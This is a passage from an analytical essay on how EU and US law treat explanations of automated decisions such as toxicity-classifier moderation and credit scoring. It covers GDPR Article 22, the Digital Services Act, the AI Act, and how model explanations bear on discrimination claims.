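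The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted the company to disclose its mathematical formula. The Court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough on its own, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain its system even if the system is complex.

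For profiling of this kind, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result, which in effect describes a counterfactual input. The words "actually applied" come close to legally requiring faithful explanations, since a plausible explanation that does not match what the system did would not satisfy them.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that further details were a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that in such cases the company must show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must be able to understand which data the system used and how it used them.

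### When a moderation decision qualifies

The ruling concerned credit, but Article 22 is not limited to credit. A moderation decision falls under it if it meets three conditions.

The decision must involve personal data. This is usually easy to establish, because the platform links each post to an account.

The decision must also be fully automated. An earlier ruling by the same court, SCHUFA, makes it harder to avoid the duty by having a second company take the final step. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. By analogy, a toxicity score from an outside supplier might count if the platform almost always follows it. This is uncertain because a toxicity score, unlike a credit score, rates a post rather than a person.

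The last condition, a legal or similarly significant effect, is the hardest to judge. Closing an account that someone depends on for income probably meets it, while hiding one post about soup probably does not. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on how to apply the GDPR, gives some support to a broad reading in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). It does not rule out that even choosing which content to show a user could be a decision with such an effect, notably if the consequences are serious.

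The board changed its guidance on moderation after a public consultation. The draft had advised platforms to avoid automated decisions with legal effects when voluntarily searching for illegal content, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB issues guidelines on GDPR-DSA tension for platforms* (2025). The digital rights network EDRi (2025) responded to the consultation by welcoming the draft's emphasis on the error rates of machine-learning moderation tools. Other respondents objected to any application of Article 22 to the automated removal of illegal content.

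According to the EDPB (2026), the final version, adopted in September 2026, treats moderation as a matter of substantial public interest for which the Digital Services Act provides suitable safeguards. Moderation therefore falls under the exception that lifts the ban on automated decisions when a law authorises them, and a platform can use a classifier to remove content even if this significantly affects the user. The user still seems to have a right to information about the decision, because Article 15(1)(h) covers the automated decisions described in Article 22 and does not exclude those that an exception permits.

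The change appears in the part of the guidelines about reports of illegal content. It is less clear that the Digital Services Act authorises a decision that enforces only the platform's own terms, as 99% of decisions do. If the platform relies on its contract with the user rather than the Act, the GDPR itself gives the user the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision.

Article 22 also sets stricter conditions for decisions based on sensitive data, such as a person's religion or ethnicity. If a classifier removes posts because users describe themselves as Muslim, its reliance on that word could be a data protection problem as well as a source of errors.

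### The AI Act and the position in the United States

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person affected by certain decisions can ask the organisation responsible what part the AI system played and what the main basis for the decision was. The article covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect. The list includes recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, but not content moderation. Article 86 therefore doesn't cover an ordinary toxicity classifier on a social network. It would probably cover a classifier that selects job candidates from their biographies.

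An EU amendment has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The right in Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

US federal law has no equivalent of Article 17. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over content they remove in good faith, and the First Amendment protects many moderation choices as speech. Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 that require large platforms to explain removals to users. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts without finally deciding whether the laws are constitutional. American lenders, by contrast, must give specific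 reasons when they refuse credit.

### A correct reason from a biased classifier

Suppose a platform forbids attacks on religious groups, and the invented toxicity classifier removes a post that calls Muslims vermin. In its statement of reasons, the platform names the rule and explains that the post attacks a religious group. This is correct, and the user has no good grounds for appeal. But the statement would be the same even if the classifier had relied mainly on the word "Muslims" and hardly at all on "vermin".

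If the classifier also removes "My Muslim neighbour brought us soup", the same statement is plainly wrong. The author can appeal by pointing to the text, and a moderator can restore the post. But this can happen without either of them learning that the classifier relied on an identity term, so it may remove the next friendly post for the same reason.

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act probably does not require the platform to reveal that an identity term affected the classifier's output. The platform must disclose that it used automated means, but not which features of the post affected the output. It must also give the "facts and circumstances relied on", but this probably does not cover the identity term, because the Act's examples concern what prompted the decision, such as a report from another user. The rest of the statement is about how the content relates to the rule.

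Brandes draws on a distinction between an explanation, which describes how someone reached a decision, and a justification, which gives reasons for accepting it. Article 17 mainly requires a justification. A user needs one to contest a single removal, but it is poor evidence about the classifier. Brandes also shows that a false record can pass every automatic check for completeness and consistency, so a regulator who checks only whether platforms have filled in every field will not discover that a decision was based on grounds other than those stated. Such errors could be harder to notice if a language model writes the reasons, since the system in *Explain the Flag* tended to produce fluent justifications for its own mistakes.

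The GDPR comes closer to requiring the missing information. If the removal of the soup post met the conditions of Article 22, the platform would have to explain what its system actually did. A faithful answer would be that without the word "Muslim", the toxicity score would have fallen from 0.62 to 0.18 and the post would have stayed up. However, the platform chooses which changes to mention.

### Explanations from a party with opposed interests

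Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this choice defeats the purpose of such laws. A developer looking for faults in a classifier wants the most informative explanation, but a bank that has refused a loan or a platform that has removed a post wants one that the other side cannot use against it. It can find one without lying, because a complicated model has no single true reason for its output and many explanations are equally defensible.

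Suppose "My Muslim neighbour makes damn good soup" scores 0.70, and the platform removes posts that score above 0.5. Without "Muslim" the post would score 0.40, and without "damn" it would score 0.45. The platform can truthfully tell the author that the post would have stayed up without the swear word, without mentioning the identity term.

Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that let a company influence an explanation, and give examples from tables of data:

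- The explanation method. Four methods gave markedly different accounts of one prediction about a person's income.
- The method's settings. These include how LIME alters the input and how a search for counterfactual inputs measures closeness. On a table of 20 facts about each loan applicant, a single model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.
- The model. Two models of diabetes data agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ even where they agreed.
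- The comparison data. In an invented lending example, comparing an applicant with everyone instead of only with their own group moved almost all the importance from one feature to another.

An outside examiner could check whether the explanations match the system's behaviour only if she were allowed to run the system on her own inputs. Bordt and colleagues argue that she should then ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing error rates between groups.

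Their examples do not involve text, but the argument probably applies to text too. Bastings and colleagues found that attribution methods can give contradictory results on text as well, so a platform could also choose between methods.

Legal experts have similar concerns. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts SHAP scores and counterfactual explanations of credit decisions, collected nine questionnaires and conducted six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and said they lacked information. The researchers also discuss the conflict of interest between the company and the person, and they could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The study was small and doesn't show what a court would accept.

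One reply is that an explanation commits the company to a claim that others can check. Dun & Bradstreet's information contradicted the result of its own assessment, and the Austrian court treated this as a sign that the information was false. Users could also compare their explanations. If a platform says it removed a post because of the word "damn" but leaves up similar posts that contain it, the explanation is at least incomplete. Users cannot run the direct tests that Bordt and colleagues recommend because they have no access to the classifier, so even a self-serving explanation may give them a starting point.

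This addresses the worry about false explanations well, but the worry about selective ones less well. The statement about the swear word is true, and an author who sees only one removed post has no other posts to compare it with.

The best reply is that an authority or court could specify which data the company must vary. The Court of Justice suggested describing how different data would have changed the result, but did not say which data. The law could, for example, require a platform to report whether a removed post would have stayed up if it had named a different group. The platform could then no longer choose to vary the swear word instead, and the post's author would learn whether the group named affected the decision.

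This reply keeps much of the original argument, because Bordt and colleagues also say that the examiner, not the company, should design the test. But it shows that a legal duty to explain can be useful if someone other than the company decides what the explanation must cover. An authority would still have to check the answers by running some of the swaps itself, and it would need other tests for dialect and names, which swapping identity terms does not cover.

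## Explanations as evidence of discrimination

An explanation can show that a classifier relied on the name of a group, but not whether this was wrong. The invented toxicity classifier gave a friendly post a slightly higher toxicity score when it contained "Jewish" than when it contained "Christian", but the platform left both versions up. People who think using group membership is wrong in itself would still object, while those who think it is wrong only because of its effects would first ask whether the platform removes harmless posts about Jews more often than harmless posts about Christians.

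### Fair process and fair outcomes

On the first view, a fair process judges people only on what bears on the decision. People usually cannot change their ethnicity or sex, and marking them down for either is insulting even if they still get the job. Supporters of this view object even when group membership helps predict the outcome. Women tend to make fewer car insurance claims than men, but the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Test-Achats* (2011) that using sex to set premiums is incompatible with equal treatment.

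On the second view, discrimination depends on who ends up worse off. An author whose harmless post is removed loses the same thing whether the classifier reacted to a religion, a dialect or a swear word. A process that ignores group membership can also pass on existing inequality, as in Dix's example of a job that requires scientific training. But equal outcomes may require treating groups differently. For example, a classifier might have to take dialect into account to be fair to people who write in African American English.

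A complaint that a classifier's decision process is discriminatory requires evidence that the classifier relies on an attribute such as gender or ethnicity. Word scores, swap tests and internal features can provide this evidence. If the complaint is about outcomes, it requires error rates for each group, which can be measured without examining the model's internals. Neither kind of evidence substitutes well for the other, because a decision that relies on gender can still be correct.

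In content moderation, outcomes seem a better starting point for judging discrimination than what the classifier relies on, because a classifier has no attitude towards anyone and so cannot insult people the way a prejudiced moderator can. Its reliance on gender, topic or ethnicity still matters, because it may cause harm on future posts even if it causes none on current ones.

### The categories of discrimination law

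European and American law each have one category that resembles the concern with process and one that resembles the concern with outcomes.

| Category | What the claimant must show | Can the defendant justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discrimination (EU) | Less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity | Rarely |
| Indirect discrimination (EU) | A neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage | Yes, if the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim |
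| Disparate treatment (US) | Intentional discrimination, or an explicit classification by a protected characteristic | Rarely |
| Disparate impact (US) | A neutral practice that disproportionately harms a group | Yes; in employment, if the practice is job-related and necessary for the business |

EU and US law differ most on intent. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) explains that direct discrimination in EU law requires no intent, so a classifier can discriminate directly even if its developers meant no harm. In the United States, most scholars have assumed that developers avoid disparate treatment if they leave protected characteristics out of the model's inputs and do not choose other inputs in order to disadvantage a group.

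*Discovering and Mitigating Indirect Bias in Attention-Based Model Explanations* compares high attention on the word "Muslim" to disparate treatment and high attention on "quran" to disparate impact. This comparison is too simple, because attention on "Muslim" doesn't indicate anyone's intent, and no word score can show how often a classifier harms one group compared with another.

All four categories apply to hiring. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the disparate impact rules in the Civil Rights Act cover automated screening of job applicants, and that the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. This is close to testing whether a classifier relies on genuine evidence.

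Content decisions are harder to challenge. EU directives forbid ethnic discrimination and, more narrowly, sex discrimination in services offered to the public, which may include social networks. But they cover religion only at work, so someone who complains that a platform penalises the word "Muslim" may have to rely on national law. American anti-discrimination statutes mostly concern employment, housing, credit, education and federally funded programmes. Section 230 and the First Amendment also protect platforms.

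### US federal policy on disparate impact

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the rules on disparate impact. An executive order of April 2025 made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (Federal Register, 2025). In September 2025, the EEOC told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact (Dorsey & Whitney, 2025). The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules on federally funded programmes in December, and several other departments followed. The Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases in August 2026 (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

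In June 2026, the Justice Department declared the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact in employment unconstitutional, saying they pressured employers to discriminate by race. By October, the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its hiring guidelines (Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

Workers can still sue, since the June opinion does not amend the Civil Rights Act or end private or state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). That could change, because a case about disparate impact is on its way to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*.

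Differences in outcomes still matter under the new policy. Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes a passage in which the opinion would let them be used to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* finds the same approach in the December rule. A model explanation could then support or weaken the inference of intent. But a classifier can learn to penalise a word without its developers wanting or noticing this, so a high word score is weak evidence of what they intended. An internal message in which they discussed the score and decided to keep the model would be much stronger evidence, though they could have known about the effect without wanting it.

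### Fundamental rights under the Digital Services Act

In the EU, the Digital Services Act partly fills the gap for content decisions. Article 14(4) requires online services to enforce their terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to users' fundamental rights. These include the right to non-discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which covers religion as well as ethnicity and sex. Article 54 lets users seek compensation for damage caused by a breach of the Act. If a swap test showed that changing only the name of the religion in a post changed whether it stayed up, that would be good evidence that the platform is not enforcing its terms objectively. But "due regard" is weaker than a ban on discrimination, and it is unclear how strictly courts will read it.

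Article 34 applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, they must assess the systemic risks of their services, including negative effects on freedom of expression and non-discrimination. Article 35 requires them to reduce these risks, and Article 37 requires independent audits. Systemic risk concerns how a moderation system works overall, so error rates for each group are the natural evidence. The process does not give individual decisions to users whose posts were removed.

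The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, summarised the risks that platforms and civil society groups had reported, including that automated moderation can misread context or cultural references and remove lawful posts. Facebook's assessment mentions "language/dialect limitations of human reviewers or classifiers". But the Board lists these problems under freedom of expression. Its section on discrimination is mostly about users who post discriminatory content and software that fails to detect it, and does not mention the wrongful removal of posts about a minority. A platform could therefore discuss discrimination at length in its assessment without testing whether its own classifier discriminates.

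The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, makes these assessments the starting point for examining AI systems built into very large platforms.

### What one removed post could prove

Suppose the person who wrote "My Muslim neighbour brought us soup" takes the platform to court in a country whose law covers religious discrimination by online services. Under the EU's equality directives, claimants only have to establish facts from which the court may presume discrimination, and the defendant then has to disprove it. If the national law follows the same pattern, the claimant does not need to explain everything the classifier does.

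The occlusion score shows that the post would have stayed up without "Muslim". But the post's author has not shown that the classifier treats Muslims worse than anyone else, because it might penalise every religion equally. In *WABE* (2021), the Court of Justice held that an employer's ban on all visible political, philosophical and religious signs was not direct discrimination, because every person may have a religion or belief. By analogy, an equal penalty on every religion would probably not be direct discrimination either.

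The swap test shows that the post would have stayed up with "Christian" in place of "Muslim". Courts often ask a very similar question, whether the claimant would have been treated better but for the protected characteristic. According to Weerts and colleagues, the characteristic must have had a significant influence on the outcome but need not have been the main cause. They also think claimants are most likely to succeed if changing the characteristic alters the decision itself, as it does here.

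The "but for" question does not always settle whether discrimination occurred. In one British case, a manager dismissed a female employee after their relationship ended, and she argued that this would not have happened to a man. The tribunal rejected her claim because the manager dismissed her over the breakup, and her sex was only part of the background. A platform would struggle to argue that "Muslim" was only background, since the word directly raised the score.

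A bigger problem is that the swap changes the neighbour's religion, not the author's. The Court of Justice has accepted that people can suffer discrimination because of someone else's group. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company had put its meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district, and the Court held that a shopkeeper there who was not Roma could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination. It is uncertain whether this extends to someone who merely mentions a Muslim neighbour.

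Suppose an audit finds that a platform wrongly removes 15% of harmless posts that mention Muslims and 5% of those that mention Christians. This supports a claim of indirect discrimination but does not show what caused the difference. For example, posts about Muslims might more often quote abuse to object to it. In *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022) recall a famous example from Berkeley, where graduate admissions seemed biased against women until researchers noticed that women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

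The platform could also reply that some errors are unavoidable and that no better classifier exists. The word score and the swap test make it harder to call the gap necessary, because they suggest that part of it comes from a word that is not evidence of abuse. The author could also cite Kennedy and colleagues' weaker penalty as evidence that a better classifier is possible. Explanations can therefore help with a claim about effects, but the author still needs the error rates.

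Binkyte and colleagues propose a further comparison, with the decisions people made before the platform introduced the classifier. For each, they calculate the total effect of the group on the outcome:

$$\text{TE} = P\big(\text{removed} \mid do(A=a_1)\big) - P\big(\text{removed} \mid do(A=a_0)\big),$$

where $do(A=a_1)$ means setting the group to $a_1$ and letting everything that depends on it change too. If the group mentioned raised the chance of removal by 3 percentage points under human moderators and by 10 under the classifier, the classifier has added 7 points. This would help a court decide whether the platform made things worse by automating its decisions. It does not measure fairness, because a classifier that exactly copied the moderators' bias would score zero. It also requires records of human decisions about similar posts, which many platforms may not have.

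### When a word stands in for a group

Proxies make direct discrimination much harder to distinguish from indirect discrimination. Weerts and colleagues separate proxy capacity, which is how well a feature reveals the group, from proxy use, which is whether the feature affects the model's output. Using a proxy can be direct discrimination if the proxy is "inextricably linked" to the protected characteristic. The Court of Justice has treated pregnancy as inextricably linked to sex, so an employer who rejects an applicant because she is pregnant discriminates directly, even though most women are not pregnant.

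British courts require an exact correspondence, so everyone the criterion disadvantages must belong to the group. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a swimming pool let people in free once they reached the state retirement age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. Only men could lose out, so this was direct discrimination. The Court of Justice seems less strict. In *WABE*, it said that a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be direct discrimination because some religions require head coverings, even though a large sign can also be political. Weerts and colleagues conclude that courts look for a deterministic link, where the person would not have the feature if they did not belong to the group, and that a statistical association is not enough. They admit that no court has said so explicitly.

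A single measure of association can hide a strong link between two variables. Weerts and colleagues examined census data on 48,842 Americans, using a measure that runs from 0 for independent variables to 1 for interchangeable ones. Sex and position in the household scored only 0.271, because categories such as "unmarried" included both sexes. Yet of the 19,716 people recorded as husbands, all but one were men. All 23 people from Laos belonged to the same racial category, but this would probably not convince a court, because the number is small and the Court of Justice has refused to presume someone's ethnicity from their country of birth.

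On this reasoning, a classifier that marks down biographies because they mention a women's college probably discriminates directly, since men have almost never attended one. Marking down biographies because they mention Morehouse College or use African American English is more likely to be indirect racial discrimination, because neither is exclusive to black people. Features can also form a proxy together. If a boys' school began admitting girls in 2000, its name alone does not reveal a former pupil's sex, but its name and a graduation date of 1990 do. A large network could combine many weak clues in this way, and nobody knows how complicated a combination courts would accept as a proxy.

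Such combinations are also hard to test. Weerts and colleagues point out that a heatmap of a face can show which pixels affect the output, but not whether skin colour is the reason. To find out, a tester would need pictures that differ only in skin colour. The same problem arises with writing style in text.

Another approach is to ask why the proxy predicts the label. Weerts and colleagues describe a definition by the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, under which relying on a feature is proxy discrimination only if the feature is predictive because of its connection with the group. The word "midwifery" predicts "nurse" mainly because of what midwives do, so relying on it would not count as proxy discrimination under this definition, whereas the overlap method described earlier would count the word as biased. Relying on it could still disadvantage men.

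### Why a clean explanation is not a defence

A company might answer a claim with an explanation that does not mention the protected characteristic. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, examine what this would prove if the explanation were mathematically exact. In their framework, an explanation of the decision $\Delta(x)$ about person $x$ is a minimal set of that person's features, $E$, that guarantees the decision:

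$$\Delta(x') = \Delta(x) \quad \text{for every possible person } x' \text{ who has the features in } E.$$

If one such explanation leaves out gender, changing only the person's gender cannot change the decision, which is a much stronger guarantee than a word score gives.

An explanation that does not mention gender does not rule out a proxy for it. Sonna and Grastien give the example of Yahya, a man whom a model rates as a good credit risk. The explanation is based on his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, his being single and his wish to buy a car. But the data contain no single women who wanted a loan for a car, so the explanation fits only men among the real applicants. Sonna and Grastien would call this a factor in proxy discrimination.

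They also prove that where a proxy exists, two models can make the same decision about every real applicant even though only one is biased by the usual definition. For instance, one model might approve "single men who want a car" and the other "single people who want a car". If there are no single women among the applicants, the models' decisions are identical, but only the first model's explanation mentions gender.

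The second model is less clearly at fault. Single women do buy cars, so their absence from the data is presumably a quirk, and the model would approve a single woman if she applied. Calling it discriminatory makes sense only if something prevents single women from applying. A court would need to know why they are missing, which no explanation of the model can show.

A claim of indirect discrimination does not require the model to use the protected characteristic. Weerts and colleagues imagine a hiring model that scores the vocabulary in application letters because vocabulary reflects education. If religious applicants had less education on average, the model would reject more of them without using religion. A faithful explanation would list the words the model used and contain nothing suspicious. The court could identify from it which criterion the employer has to justify, but the employer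 would still have to show that the job requires that vocabulary.

Similarly, Weerts and colleagues intend their tests to raise red flags, and they warn developers not to treat clean results as a certificate of non-discrimination.

### Testing for ethnic bias without knowing anyone's ethnicity

A platform can test for bias by swapping identity terms in posts without knowing who wrote them, but to find out whether it wrongly removes more posts by black users, it needs to know which users are black. The General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids companies to process data about ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Gender is not on this list, so gender bias is easier to test for. Guessing ethnicity from names or dialect introduces errors and may also count as processing sensitive data.

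The AI Act's original exception for using sensitive data to look for bias covered only providers of high-risk systems, which do not include ordinary content classifiers. The 2026 amendment replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems. A social network can now use sensitive data to look for bias in its toxicity classifier if the bias could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

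The company may process the data only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. It must secure the data and restrict access to it, record why it needed the data, and delete it once it has corrected the bias. The European Commission had proposed the looser standard of "necessary", but Parliament and the Council insisted on strict necessity, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. The EU's data protection bodies had also recommended strict necessity, according to the National Law Review.

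A platform would struggle to meet these conditions for a test of identity terms, because invented sentences such as those in HateCheck usually work. It has a better case for testing how the classifier treats dialect. No template captures how people write, so this test works best with real posts by people whose ethnicity is known.

Article 4a permits such tests but does not require them. It also forbids the company to give anyone else access to the sensitive data, so a claimant cannot use it to run an independent test. Yet claimants may have the strongest motive to look for a fairer alternative. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, an American law article, argues that they are in the best position to hold defendants accountable, but only if they can get the data for testing.
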